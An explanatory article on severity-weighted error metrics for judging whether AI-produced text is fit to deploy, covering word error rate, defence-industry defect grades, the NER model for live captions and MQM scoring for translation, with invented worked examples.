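# Severity-weighted error metrics for deciding when AI output is good enough to deploy

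## Error rates, severity and acceptance thresholds

A severity-weighted error metric scores text by counting serious mistakes more heavily than trivial ones, whereas simpler metrics count every mistake equally. Evaluators apply severity-weighted metrics to live captions, translations and clinical notes, many of which AI systems now produce. Some organisations require the score to meet a threshold before they accept the text or deploy the system.

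Suppose an AI scribe, which is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, produces two 1,000-word notes with ten errors each. In note A, all ten errors are misspellings that a reader can easily correct. Note B has nine such misspellings and one wrong dose, 50 milligrams instead of the 5 milligrams the doctor said. The error rate, which is the number of errors divided by the amount of output, is 10 / 1,000, or 1%, for both notes, so a hospital that saw only the error rate would have no reason to prefer note A.

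### What an error rate counts

An error has to be an error against something. In speech recognition that something is a reference, a correct transcript that a person has made of the words actually spoken. Software lines up the recogniser's output with the reference in the way that needs the fewest changes. It then counts substitutions (one word in place of another), deletions (spoken words that are missing) and insertions (words nobody said). The word error rate, or WER, is the total divided by the length of the reference:

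WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) calculates the word error rate (WER) for a fragment of a telephone call. The speaker said 13 words, and the transcript has six substitutions, one deletion and three insertions, so the WER is (6 + 1 + 3) / 13, or 76.9%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions add to the numerator but not to the denominator.

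Word error rate (WER) counts each change as one error, whatever it does to the meaning. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a recogniser turning "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't some extra bleeding". That is one substitution in five words, a WER of 20%. Replacing "some" with "sum" would also give a WER of 20%.

*Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) presents the equal treatment of errors as the main advantage of WER, because it keeps the metric simple to apply. Two people who apply the same counting rules to the same transcript and reference get the same number, without having to agree on how serious each error is. Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers generally like the idea of giving a word such as "Tuesday" more weight than "of", but have found it hard to agree on a metric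 that works in every application.

Even the plain count involves some judgement. Before computing WER, evaluators normally remove "uh" and "um" from both texts, write numbers and dates in one format, and merge British and American spellings. Each of these rules removes a class of differences from the count, which amounts to deciding that those differences don't matter.

A translation or a clinical note can be right in many different wordings, so comparing it word by word with one reference is a poor test. Evaluators can instead judge it against a set of requirements. *MQM Terminology*, a glossary from the web standards body W3C for a framework that scores translations, defines an error as a breach of a rule of good writing or translation "according to specifications". The error count therefore depends partly on whoever writes the specification and whoever decides how to count repeated errors.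 The glossary lets evaluators reduce the count when the same error recurs, so ten misspellings of one drug name might count as fewer than ten errors.

### Grades, weights and the general formula

The usual remedy for counting all errors equally came from factories. *A Method of Rating Manufactured Product* (1928) described a quality rate for equipment and materials entering the plant of the Bell System, the American telephone network, which also used the rate to judge the workmanship of individual operators. *Statistical methods in quality control X. Classification of defects and quality rating* (1946) explained that the percentage of defective units works well enough for a simple product inspected for a few characteristics but fails for a product with many. It therefore classed defects by seriousness and rated quality on that basis.

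An error's severity grade classifies it by how bad it is. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) used three grades. A critical defect is one that, based on judgement and experience, would endanger people who use or depend on the product, or would probably stop a major item such as a ship or an aircraft from doing its job. A major defect is likely to cause failure or materially reduce the product's usefulness, and a minor defect is unlikely to do either. By these definitions, the misspellings in A and B are minor and the wrong dose is critical. Translation evaluators use similar names for their grades. Ellis and colleagues had clinicians grade transcription errors by how much each error changed a reader's understanding of the patient's condition.

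A grade is only a label until someone attaches a price to it. The weight is the number of penalty points for one error of a given grade. With weights in hand, the severity-weighted score is the sum of the penalty points divided by the amount of output:

S = (sum over grades k of w_k × n_k) / N

Here n_k is the number of errors in grade k, w_k is that grade's weight and N is the number of words. Evaluators accept the output if its score, S, is no higher than the acceptance threshold, T.

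We can score outputs A and B with two invented sets of weights. The gentle set assigns 1 point to a minor error, 3 to a major one and 5 to a critical one. The steep set assigns 1, 10 and 50. Under the gentle weights, B scores (9 × 1 + 1 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.014 points per word, or 14 per 1,000 words. The threshold, also invented, is 15 points per 1,000 words.

| Weights (minor / major / critical) | Output A | Output B | Verdict at T = 15 |
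|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 | 10 | Accept both |
| Gentle: 1 / 3 / 5 | 10 | 14 | Accept both |
| Steep: 1 / 10 / 50 | 10 | 59 | Accept A, reject B |

The first row is the plain error rate again. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) defines a severity-weighted character error rate (the counterpart of WER for single characters) for text that software reads from page images. This metric is also designed to equal the ordinary rate when every error has a weight of one. An evaluator who reports a plain error rate has therefore also chosen weights, under which a misspelling and a tenfold overdose count the same.

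Only the ratios between the weights, and the ratio of the threshold to them, affect the verdict. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by four changes no verdict. The absolute size of the weights does affect how the score compares with the ordinary error rate. Nguyen and Zang weight each error between zero and one, so their score can never exceed that rate. For example, six errors in a line of 35 characters give a character error rate of 0.171, but a weighted score of 0.054 if their weights sum to 1.90. The weights in the gentle and steep sets above start at one, so those scores can never fall below the ordinary rate.

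### The choices inside the formula

The counts n_k depend on what the evaluator counts as an error and which grade each error gets. If a second evaluator grades the wrong dose as major, B's score falls from 59 points to 19 under the steep weights. Under the gentle weights, the same disagreement changes the score by two points.

The result also depends on the weight given to each severity grade. At the invented threshold of 15, output B passes if a critical error weighs no more than six times as much as a minor one, and fails otherwise. Wei and Zhao (2026), in *KeyASRBench*, raise this difficulty about speech transcripts. Even if a name matters more than a filler word, they find it unclear whether its weight should be 2, 5 or 10, given uses as different as subtitles, meetings, finance and car control. Output B would pass at 2 and 5 but fail at 10. Wei and Zhao's own metric avoids this choice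 by counting errors only in phrases that annotators picked out beforehand. This effectively gives those phrases a weight of one and all other words a weight of zero. These are still weights, but they are easier to state and check.

Adding penalty points together is also a choice. It means that enough misspellings count as much as an overdose, and that a long stretch of clean text can offset an overdose. Under the steep weights, a 5,000-word output whose only error is the wrong dose scores 50 / 5,000, or 10 points per 1,000 words. This is the same score as output A with its ten misspellings, and it passes. Some schemes therefore add a severe-error limit, a separate maximum for the worst errors that good performance elsewhere cannot offset. The Department of Defense standard already allowed inspectors to set different limits for different groups of defects.

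The right acceptance threshold depends on what the output is for. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes two hypothetical clients. One buys legal translation and tolerates five penalty points per 1,000 words. The other needs technical help that users write for each other and tolerates 28. If a minor error carries one point, the legal client would reject even output A. The second client would accept A under either set of weights, but would accept B only under the gentle weights. A threshold therefore means very little without its weights. Translation schemes often subtract the penalty points per 100 words from 100, so that a higher score is better. The two clients' limits then become 99.5 and 97.2, and output passes if its score meets or exceeds the client's limit.

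A threshold can also be mistaken for permission to make errors up to the limit. The Department of Defense standard warned that its limit, the acceptable quality level, did not give a contractor the right to supply any defective item.

The people with a stake in these decisions have different things to lose, so a vendor, a hospital and a patient could each fill in the formula in good faith and reach different verdicts on output B.

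### Three uses of a score

People use scores like these to compare systems, to find errors that need fixing and to decide whether to deploy. *Overview of Evaluation in Speech and Natural Language Processing*, a 1990s handbook chapter by Hirschman and Thompson, calls these performance, diagnostic and adequacy evaluation. People need the most from the scores when they are deciding whether to deploy.

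To compare A with B, an evaluator needs to know only which score is lower. A scores lower whenever a critical error has more weight than a minor one, whether the critical weight is 2 or 50. More generally, if one output has no more errors than the other at or above each severity grade, any weights that rise with severity will rank it at least as high. The choice of weights can change the ranking only when each output has fewer errors than the other on at least one of these counts. For example, an output of the same length with 30 misspellings and no wrong dose scores 30 under both the gentle and the steep weights. B scores 14 under the gentle weights and 59 under the steep ones, so B ranks higher under the gentle weights and lower under the steep ones.

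Comparisons can also remain valid when measurement is inaccurate in some ways. If evaluators miss half the errors at every severity level in both outputs, both scores halve and the ranking doesn't change.

Finding errors to fix takes even less arithmetic. An editor with ten minutes for output B wants a list with the wrong dose at the top, and sorting the errors by grade is enough to produce it, with no total or threshold. Nguyen and Zang recommend their severity penalties for ordering the errors a person should check, and a character error rate, computed after the usual tidying of the text, for scoring a whole transcription. Developers want a diagnosis that shows where a system fails across many kinds of input, and that they can repeat on the next version to see whether a change has broken anything.

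A deployment decision compares the score with a fixed threshold, T, so the score itself has to be accurate. If evaluators overlook half the errors, a system whose true score is 24 points per 1,000 words appears to score 12 and passes a limit of 15 that it should have failed. An error in the weights can also reverse the decision without changing the ranking. With minor errors weighted at one point, output B passes when critical errors are weighted at six and fails when they are weighted at seven, though A ranks ahead of it in both cases. W3C's glossary defines reliability as consistent results from repeat evaluations under the same instructions, and validity as the extent to which a metric measures what it is supposed to measure. Evaluators who all overlook the same half of the errors therefore produce scores that are reliable but not valid.

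There is some reason to trust model rankings more than the scores themselves. Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that the order of models on one test set has tended to hold on others, while accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets. He is writing about benchmarks in general, not severity-weighted scores, and he adds that rankings have become less stable for language models, partly because outsiders don't know what data a model was trained on.

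A decision to deploy also covers outputs that do not exist yet. Rejecting output B affects only one note, but a hospital that approves the scribe accepts thousands of future notes based on a sample, so the sample has to resemble them in its patients, accents and drugs. The acceptable quality level in the Department of Defense standard similarly describes a continuing series of batches, and does not on its own give the chance that inspectors will accept or reject any particular batch.

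Hirschman and Thompson described adequacy as fitness for a purpose, including how well a system does what its users require and at what cost. They warned that finding out what those users need may take considerable work. They thought the methods of the other two kinds of evaluation could help but would probably not be enough. For example, how easily a buyer can customise a system may decide whether it suits that buyer, but tests of performance or coverage would probably miss this.

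## How live captioning weights errors

Live captions show the speech in a news bulletin, sports match or public meeting as on-screen text within seconds, mainly for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers. Nobody has time to check the captions before they appear, so some errors are almost inevitable. Several regulators and many broadcasters score captions with the NER model, which weights errors by severity and sets 98% as the pass mark.

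### Why word error rate misjudges edited captions

Stenographers make captions by typing shorthand on a special keyboard, pressing several keys at once to write a syllable, word or phrase. They train for three to four years, according to *The use of artificial intelligence in the assessment of live subtitling quality* (Romero-Fresco, Alonso Amigo and Alonso Bacigalupe, 2024). Respeakers repeat what they hear in the programme, dictating the punctuation too, and speech-recognition software turns their words into captions. With automatic speech recognition (ASR), the software transcribes the programme directly, without a human captioner.

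Human captioners often shorten what they hear, partly to keep up and partly to give viewers time to look at the picture. According to *Fit for What Purpose?* (Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen, 2025), they cut about 6–7% of the words in the United States, 15% in the United Kingdom and up to 33% in Spain. Automatic captions keep nearly every word.

WER counts every word the captioner cuts as an error, even if the caption keeps the meaning. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker (2017), in *Quality assessment in interlingual live subtitling*, give the example of a speaker who takes 25 words to say that you have to try to put out a good performance and that it's a kind of stepping stone. The captioner leaves out "well, you know", "I mean, yeah" and other fillers, and makes the same point in 14 words. Compared word by word, the caption has 11 deletions and one substitution, so the WER is 48% and the accuracy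 is 52%.

The same mismatch can raise software's error rate. Lucca, Corso and Pierri (2025), in *From Speech to Subtitles*, tested four ASR systems on 50 hours of Italian television, using the broadcaster's edited subtitles as the reference. They advise caution about the resulting WER, because even a word-perfect transcript will differ from a subtitle that a professional has rephrased.

From 2012, Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, required live English captions to be 95% accurate on a verbatim test, but only 19% of 265 monitored programmes passed, as Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen report. In 2014 the broadcasters told the regulator that they were all breaching the rule (CRTC, 2019). The CRTC suspended the requirement in 2016 while broadcasters, captioning companies and associations of deaf and hard-of-hearing people tried out the NER model.

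### How the NER model works

Pablo Romero-Fresco, who studies media accessibility at the University of Vigo in Spain, introduced the model in 2011 and developed it further with Juan Martínez. An evaluator puts a verbatim transcript beside the captions and divides the speech into idea units, which are stretches of about seven words that express one idea. For each difference, the evaluator asks whether the viewer loses any meaning or has to stop and puzzle over a word. If neither happens, the change is a "correct edition" and costs nothing. Otherwise it is an edition error if the captioner left something out or paraphrased it badly, and a recognition error if the speech-recognition software or the stenographer's equipment produced the wrong text. The score is:

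Accuracy = (N − E − R) / N × 100

N is the number of words in the captions, E is the sum of the penalties for edition errors and R is the sum for recognition errors. The penalty depends on what the error does to the viewer:

| Grade | Penalty | Effect on the viewer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.25 | Can still follow the meaning, or loses only a detail | "For people" instead of "Four people" |
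| Standard | 0.5 | Is confused, or loses a whole idea | "hell of even" instead of "Halloween" |
| Serious | 1 | Reads a believable statement that is false | "50%" instead of "15%" |

Romero-Fresco and Martinez, in *A Comparative Study of Accuracy in Live Subtitling*, connect these grades to comments that deaf viewers made in DTV4ALL, a European research project. One viewer said of errors that are easy to see through, "I'm deaf, not stupid." Another called false captions "not errors, but lies".

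Viewers who read "hell of even" know that something has gone wrong, but they have no reason to doubt a caption that wrongly says the government cut spending by 50%, and deaf viewers can't check it against the sound. A credible false sentence is weighted twice as heavily as a missing one because it misinforms viewers rather than just leaving them uninformed. GALMA's *Respeaking*, a guide from Romero-Fresco's research group, likewise describes serious errors as ones that viewers don't recognise because they can look correct.

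But whether viewers can notice an error does not fully explain its grade. According to the CRTC's guidelines, viewers may not notice a missing sentence either, yet the deduction is only 0.5. An omission can also create a falsehood. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker describe a speaker who said that the big question was the US and whether it was about to slip into recession. The caption dropped "the US and", which is a serious error because it made the sentence seem to be about a recession in the UK, which the speaker had just mentioned.

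The grades also don't reflect what a viewer might do with the false information. The CRTC tells evaluators to ignore the importance of the topic, because they cannot know each viewer's priorities. A caption that named the wrong goalscorer would lose one point, and so would one that gave the wrong evacuation route. The Department of Defense, by contrast, graded defects by the harm they could lead to. The weights also cover a fairly narrow range. A serious error counts twice as much as a standard error and four times as much as a minor one.

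### A worked example

The following news item and its captions are invented.

| Spoken | Caption | Grade | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well, good evening. | Good evening. | Correct edition | 0 |
| The city council has voted to close the Mill Road bridge for repairs from Monday. | The city council has voted to close the mill road bridge for repairs from Monday. | Minor recognition error | 0.25 |
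| Engineers found cracks in two of the supports last week. | Engineers found cracks in two of the supports. | Minor edition error | 0.25 |
| Buses will be diverted, you know, through the town centre. | Buses will be diverted through the town centre. | Correct edition | 0 |
| The work will take about fifteen weeks. | The work will take about fifty weeks. | Serious recognition error | 1 |
| Cyclists can still use the footpath. | (no caption) | Standard edition error | 0.5 |

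The captions contain 40 words. The edition errors add up to 0.75 points and the recognition errors to 1.25, so the accuracy is (40 − 0.75 − 1.25) / 40 × 100 = 95%, and the captions fail. In Canada, N also includes punctuation marks, so the five full stops would raise N to 45 and the score to 95.6%.

The WER, which normally ignores capital letters, would be 23.5%, or 12 errors in 51 spoken words. Half of the errors are the words of the missing sentence about cyclists, and only one is the wrong number of weeks. Under the NER model, the wrong number accounts for half of the total penalty and the missing sentence for a quarter.

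### Where the 98% threshold came from

Romero-Fresco and colleagues trace the threshold to the DTV4ALL viewer tests and say that later studies in Canada and Poland confirmed it. The BBC was already reporting accuracy close to that threshold. It put the average for its live subtitles at 98% in its response to a 2013 consultation by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator.

In the Canadian trial, Romero-Fresco trained 11 hearing evaluators and 10 who were deaf or hard of hearing. The working group that ran the trial concluded that trained evaluators produced reliable scores, in line with what viewers wanted. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker cite Polish research in which NER scores corresponded well with viewers' impressions. This is evidence that the scores track viewers' opinions, but it is weaker evidence for a pass mark of 98, since the scores could track opinions equally well if the mark were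 97 or 99.

Ofcom used the number as a benchmark. It required the BBC, ITV, Channel 4, Channel 5 and Sky to measure their live subtitles and, in *Measuring the quality of live subtitling* (2013), arranged for a University of Roehampton team to validate the results. In a 2015 announcement, Ofcom described 98% and above as good accuracy and said 77% of programmes had reached that level in October and November 2014.

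Canada has required live English captions to score at least 98 since March 2020, and each broadcaster must have certified evaluators score ten minutes from each of two programmes a month. One captioning company had asked for 99 because it thought the scoring too lenient. A group of independent stations had asked for 97 for the first four years, warning that it might be hard for captions from voice-recognition software to reach 98. The CRTC refused both requests. Its main argument against 99 was that other countries used 98. Romero-Fresco and Martinez also list Spain's official UNE subtitling guidelines among the documents that include the model.

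A score of 98 allows two penalty points per 100 words, whatever mix of errors they come from.

### Accuracy of human and automatic captions

*The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* (Romero-Fresco and Fresno, 2023) is the main historical comparison and combines four studies from 2018 to 2022. Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen later tested Lexi, an automatic system from the captioning company AI-Media, on clips that examiners use to certify human captioners. The newest results are from *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026), for which two certified evaluators scored 70 clips of American television. Each clip had the captions that viewers originally received, most of them probably produced by humans, and a second set from the ASR company AppTek.

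| Material | Study | Human (%) | Automatic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2018: 8 clips, 58 minutes | Romero-Fresco and Fresno | 97.0 | 95.7 |
| US, 2020: 3 clips, 30 minutes | Romero-Fresco and Fresno | 98.8 | 96.3 |
| US, 2021: 30 minutes of television | Romero-Fresco and Fresno | 99.4 | 96.3 |
| Canada, 2019–21: 440 ten-minute samples | Romero-Fresco and Fresno | 98.9 | 60% of samples below 98 |
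| 10 English clips, published 2025 | Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen | not tested | 98.56 |
| 10 Spanish clips, published 2025 | Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen | not tested | 98.26 |
| US, recorded 2024: 70 clips | Thompson and colleagues | 95.3 (original TV captions) | 94.3 |

The Canadian broadcasters chose their own samples, which may have inflated the results. Still, two of them showed how much preparation can improve automatic captions. Both added local names to the software's vocabulary, and one also loaded scripts before broadcast. In 2020–21, 52 of their 55 samples reached 98%.

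Lexi's averages passed, but it did badly when several people talked quickly. Its captions for a podcast with four internet celebrities scored 95.3%. Much of the difficulty was showing who was speaking. Lexi's averages would have been 99.03% in English and 98.77% in Spanish without speaker errors. Apart from those, about 89% of its English errors were minor and fewer than 1% were serious.

The lower scores in 2026 are not evidence that ASR got worse, because the clips, software and scoring conventions all differed. Thompson and colleagues' evaluators followed American style guidelines written when stenography was the norm, and many of the ASR errors were missing speaker labels or wrong punctuation. The original TV captions often lacked whole passages, and transmission faults may also have lowered their scores. Only 11 of the 70 TV caption sets and 4 of the 70 ASR sets reached 98.

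The 2018 study also shows that the weights can decide which system scores higher. Google's captions had about 28 errors a minute and Microsoft's about 21, but 35% of Microsoft's errors were standard or serious, compared with 20% of Google's. Microsoft still scored slightly higher, at 96% to Google's 95.5%, because Google's many minor errors added up. The steep weights used earlier for the clinical notes (1, 10 and 50) would reverse that order, with Google losing about 90 points a minute and Microsoft about 104 on the same rounded figures.

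### Translated captions and automatic scoring

Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker adapted the model for captions in a different language from the speech. Their NTR model replaces edition errors with translation errors (T), which cover both content and form, and keeps three grades of severity. Recognition errors remain separate because a system can transcribe a sentence incorrectly and then also mistranslate it. The European Parliament's automatic tool for captioning debates in other languages can make both kinds of error, and Romero-Fresco and Fresno reported that it fell far short of the required quality in its first tests.

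Romero-Fresco and colleagues built NER Buddy to reduce the work of scoring. The software aligns the captions with the transcript, and a large language model grades the differences. In an early test, the model gave the same grade as human evaluators to 71% of 105 errors. On one set of ASR captions, its overall score was 6.29 points below the human score because it found three times as many errors. After the developers trained it on human-scored examples, the gap fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 points.

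These gaps compare overall scores, so errors the software grades too harshly can cancel out errors it grades too leniently. The human scores in the final tests were also about 98.1%, so close to the threshold that a small discrepancy could turn a pass into a fail. The developers aimed to come within 0.4 points of the human scores.

NER Buddy also had trouble with context. When a captioner left out 87 words of sports commentary describing what viewers could already see, the software marked several errors, although human evaluators would normally have accepted the cut. It also could not distinguish standard errors from serious ones until the developers renamed the categories "nonsensical information" and "misleading information".

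### Metrics based on viewers' judgements

Other researchers have tried to derive the weights more directly from caption users. In the United States, researchers developed the weighted word error rate (WWER) by surveying caption viewers about which errors in live news were worst, and then automated the scoring. Automated Caption Evaluation (ACE) came in 2017, followed by ACE2 in 2019. ACE2 uses a language model to estimate how important each word is in its context, and combines this with how far the wrong word's meaning is from the right one. Replacing a key noun with an unrelated word therefore counts as a much worse error than losing "the". Both ACE metrics have been validated with deaf and hard-of-hearing people, but on transcripts, not television captions.

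Thompson and colleagues tested WER, ACE2 and NER against the ratings of 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing. The participants gave 4,832 pairs of ratings, scoring caption quality and how much they had understood on seven-point scales. Thompson and colleagues write that nobody had explicitly compared NER with viewers' judgements before, which seems to conflict with the Polish research that Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker cite.

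For the original TV captions with the delay removed, the correlation with quality ratings was 0.69 for WER, 0.65 for NER and 0.63 for ACE2, ignoring the sign (1 would be a perfect match). With only 70 clips, these differences are too small to rank the metrics, but there is no sign that weighting errors by severity helped. The correlations were much weaker for ASR captions, at 0.39 for WER, 0.38 for NER and 0.29 for ACE2. An earlier study with 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants found that ACE2 matched ratings better than WER did, but the larger study did not reproduce this result.

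NER did better at comparing the two kinds of captions, with the smallest bias of the three metrics. Viewers rated them almost equally, at 5.09 for the TV captions and 5.20 for ASR. NER scored the ASR captions one point lower than the TV captions, while WER made them look far better, with an error rate of 17% against 34%. A broadcaster that used WER to choose between human and automatic captions would therefore have greatly overestimated the advantage of the automatic ones.

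The ratings also raise doubt about the threshold. Viewers gave captions more than five out of seven when they were in time with the sound, even though those captions averaged about 95% on NER, well below the 98% pass mark. A viewer who gives a five might not accept those captions every day, but the ratings don't support the idea that quality becomes unacceptable just below 98%.

Delay mattered more than any of this. When the researchers restored the original delay, which averaged 8.5 seconds, the rating of the TV captions fell from 5.09 to 3.66. The NER formula does not include delay, but evaluators can comment on it and can overrule the score in their written conclusion. Canada separately limits average delay to six seconds.

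### Objections to NER

Some deaf viewers want every word. NER lets captioners cut words without penalty as long as they keep the meaning, so the evaluator decides what viewers can do without. The CRTC itself still calls verbatim captioning the ideal and allows editing only as a last resort. The working group replied that captioners who try to keep every word fall behind and then drop long passages to catch up. Very fast captions also exclude some readers, including deaf people whose first language is a sign language. This defence of editing is weaker for ASR, which can keep up with the speaker, though viewers still have to read at that speed.

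Scoring is also slow, and it depends on judgement. In the Canadian trial, evaluators with three hours of training gave inconsistent scores, and certification by Romero-Fresco made their scores more consistent. In Ofcom's project, evaluators' scores differed by only 0.1 points. But evaluators can disagree much more when they follow different conventions. Some accept a missing comma after "however" because they see captions as a transcript of speech, while others count it as a 0.25 error because viewers read captions as text. In the 2018 study, ignoring punctuation and related capitalisation errors raised the average score for automatic captions from 95.7% to 97.3%.

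That makes it harder to defend one threshold for every country. Canada adapted the error definitions to its own practices, and Romero-Fresco attested that the scores would remain comparable. The American evaluators in 2026 used US style guidelines, so a score of 98 may be harder to reach under their evaluation than under Canada's. Canada's rule also covers only English captions. For live French captions, the CRTC's *TV Access for People who are Deaf or Hard of Hearing* gives a target of 85%, under a separate framework that the regulator left unchanged when it adopted NER.

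## How translation weights errors

Translation buyers, unlike broadcasters of live captions, usually have time to check a text before anyone relies on it. An evaluator usually scores a sample and compares the score with a limit the buyer has set. The most widely used framework for this is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which lets each buyer decide which errors to count and how heavily to weight each one.

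### Schemes before MQM

In the 1990s many translation companies scored work on their own spreadsheets, and the same text could score well on one and badly on another. The Localization Industry Standards Association (LISA) offered a shared model for software and its manuals that gave each error 1, 5 or 10 penalty points depending on severity. In 1997 the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) set up a task force to write a metric for car service manuals, and this metric became the standard J2450.

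*Deploying the SAE J2450 Translation Quality Metric in MT Projects* (Schütz, 1999) describes the proposed metric. An evaluator assigns each error to one of eight classes, such as wrong term, omission or misspelling, labels it serious or minor, and then gives it a weight from 1 (hardly affects the repair job) to 5 (very serious). When Schütz adapted the metric to machine translation, he gave every misspelling a weight of 5, because a misspelling by software points to a fault that a developer needs to fix. This weighting suits finding software faults, but it makes the score a poor guide to how translation errors could affect repairs.

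J2450 covers both human and machine translation, but it doesn't measure style. SAE International (2005) therefore considers it unsuitable for owner's manuals and marketing. MQM's developers, who began work in 2012 with European Union funding, wanted a framework for any kind of text. They published a long list of possible errors, and each buyer picks the relevant ones.

### Error types and severity grades in MQM

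The list has seven broad categories: terminology, accuracy, linguistic conventions, style, locale conventions (such as date formats), audience appropriateness, and design and markup. Each category has narrower types. Accuracy, for example, includes omission, addition and mistranslation. Mistranslation includes hallucination by a machine-translation system.

Evaluators give each error a type and a severity grade. MQM calls the weight for a grade its "severity multiplier", and these are the default values:

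| Grade | Multiplier | Effect on the text's use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | None, or the translator is not at fault | The client changes a term after delivery |
| Minor | 1 | Little or none | "To who it may concern" |
| Major | 5 | Seriously impairs understanding or use | The Italian *ape* (bee) becomes "monkey" in a book about insects |
| Critical | 25 | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious harm | A centrifuge's weight limit of 2 pounds becomes 2 kilograms |

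The European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), which explains how Parliament marks the translations it buys, defines the severity grades more simply. A minor error doesn't affect whether people can use or understand the text, a major error does, and a critical error makes the text unfit for use.

These definitions depend on what the text is for. The same error can be critical in one project and minor or neutral in another, according to *Preliminary Stage*, part of an online MQM tutorial. Canada's caption evaluators, by contrast, must ignore how important the topic is. Severity in MQM can also depend on where an error appears. Lommel and colleagues' definition of a major error includes errors in a highly visible part of the text, so a misspelling on the cover of a report could be major even though every reader would understand it.

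Buyers can also assign a weight to each type of error, which multiplies the severity penalty. The default weight is 1 for every type. A law firm might double the weight for accuracy, so that a major mistranslation carries a penalty of 10 points and a major style error still carries 5.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator finds ten minor errors, four major ones and one critical one in a 1,000-word translation. With the default multipliers, the penalty is 10 × 1 + 4 × 5 + 1 × 25 = 55 points. MQM's raw score is

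Raw score = 100 × (1 − penalty points / words)

which gives 94.5.

Lommel and colleagues describe the raw score as the share of the text that is free of errors, but it can't literally be a share, because penalty points don't measure how many words are wrong. A ten-word sentence with one critical error would have a raw score of −150.

The European Parliament's multipliers are 50, 150 and 1,500, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 30, compared with MQM's 1 to 5 to 25. MQM's developers first proposed multipliers of 1, 10 and 100, which are also in the table.

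| Multipliers (minor / major / critical) | Minor errors | Major errors | Critical error | Total | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM default: 1 / 5 / 25 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 55 | 45% |
| European Parliament: 50 / 150 / 1,500 | 500 | 600 | 1,500 | 2,600 | 58% |
| First MQM version: 1 / 10 / 100 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 150 | 67% |

A critical error counts about as heavily relative to a minor one under Parliament's multipliers (30 times as much) as under MQM's (25 times). Critical errors make up a larger share of the penalty under Parliament's multipliers mainly because Parliament gives major errors less weight. All three sets of multipliers rise much more steeply with severity than the NER model for captions, in which the worst error counts only four times as much as a minor one.

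Parliament then converts the penalty into a mark out of 100:

Quality mark = 100 − 100 × penalty points / characters

If the 1,000 words contain 6,000 characters and every error type has a weight of 1, the mark is 57. The critical error alone accounts for 25 of the 43 lost marks. The same error would lose 10 marks in a sample of 15,000 characters, and all 100 in a sample of 1,500. Parliament treats shorter samples as if they had 1,500 characters. Without that rule, a single minor error in a 300-character sample would deduct 17 marks instead of 3.

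### Turning a tolerance into a pass mark

Raw scores are hard to interpret because almost every acceptable translation scores close to 100. In Lommel and colleagues' example, the legal client tolerates 5 penalty points per 1,000 words and the technical-help client tolerates 28, yet their raw pass marks are less than three marks apart. In April 2024 the MQM Council, a volunteer group that maintains the framework, published a linear calibrated model that lets both clients use the same pass mark.

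The buyer first decides how many penalty points are acceptable in 1,000 words. The council suggests asking how many minor errors would still be a pass, and how many major ones. A buyer who answers "ten minor or two major" tolerates 10 points. The buyer then picks a convenient pass mark, such as 85, and the model stretches the scale so that a text with exactly the tolerated number of points scores 85:

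Calibrated score = 100 − penalty points per 1,000 words × (100 − pass mark) / tolerated points

Each penalty point lowers the score by 15 / 5 = 3 marks for the legal client and by 15 / 28, or about 0.54 marks, for the technical-help client. A translation with 10 penalty points per 1,000 words has a raw score of 99 in both cases, but it scores 70 for the legal client and fails, while it scores 94.6 for the technical-help client and passes.

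Calibration doesn't change whether a text passes, because the text passes if its penalty points are within the buyer's tolerance, whatever the scale. But the calibration questions can reveal a problem with the weights. If a buyer would accept ten minor errors but only one major error, no single tolerance fits both limits with multipliers of 1 and 5, and the buyer should probably give major errors a higher multiplier.

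Buyers can also use past decisions to set the weights. Lommel and colleagues describe an organisation whose evaluators used to mark errors and decide separately whether a translation was acceptable. Some translations with two or three errors had failed, and some with twenty had passed. The organisation calculated the average number of errors at which translations became unacceptable, then tried several sets of weights to see which came closest to that threshold. It tested its choice on new translations and asked evaluators whether the score matched their impression.

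A text with one critical error and three minor ones scores 28 points, so the technical-help client would accept it if it looked only at the total, even though a critical error by definition makes a text unfit for use. Many organisations prevent this by setting a severe-error limit of zero, which fails any text with a critical error.

### Why long texts have a different limit

The linear model allows ten times as many errors in ten times as much text. A large translation buyer told the MQM Council that this was too harsh on short samples and too lenient on long ones. Its evaluators might fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation, but they would rather fail a seven-page sample at three or four than wait for seven. The council attributes this to readers becoming more alert to errors after noticing a few.

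In *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025) surveyed quality managers at three large companies or institutions that buy translations. They asked the managers to judge, without calculating, how many minor errors would be acceptable in samples of 1 to 20 pages. The acceptable number rose quickly with sample length at first and then flattened out. A logarithmic curve explained 94% of the variation in the answers, while a straight line explained 4%.

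Their model sets the tolerated penalty at

E(x) = a × ln(1 + bx)

where x is the length of the sample and the buyer's answers for two lengths determine a and b. With invented values of a = 14.4 and b = 1, and x in thousands of words, the buyer tolerates 10 points in 1,000 words, 26 in 5,000 and 35 in 10,000. The linear rule would allow 10, 50 and 100.

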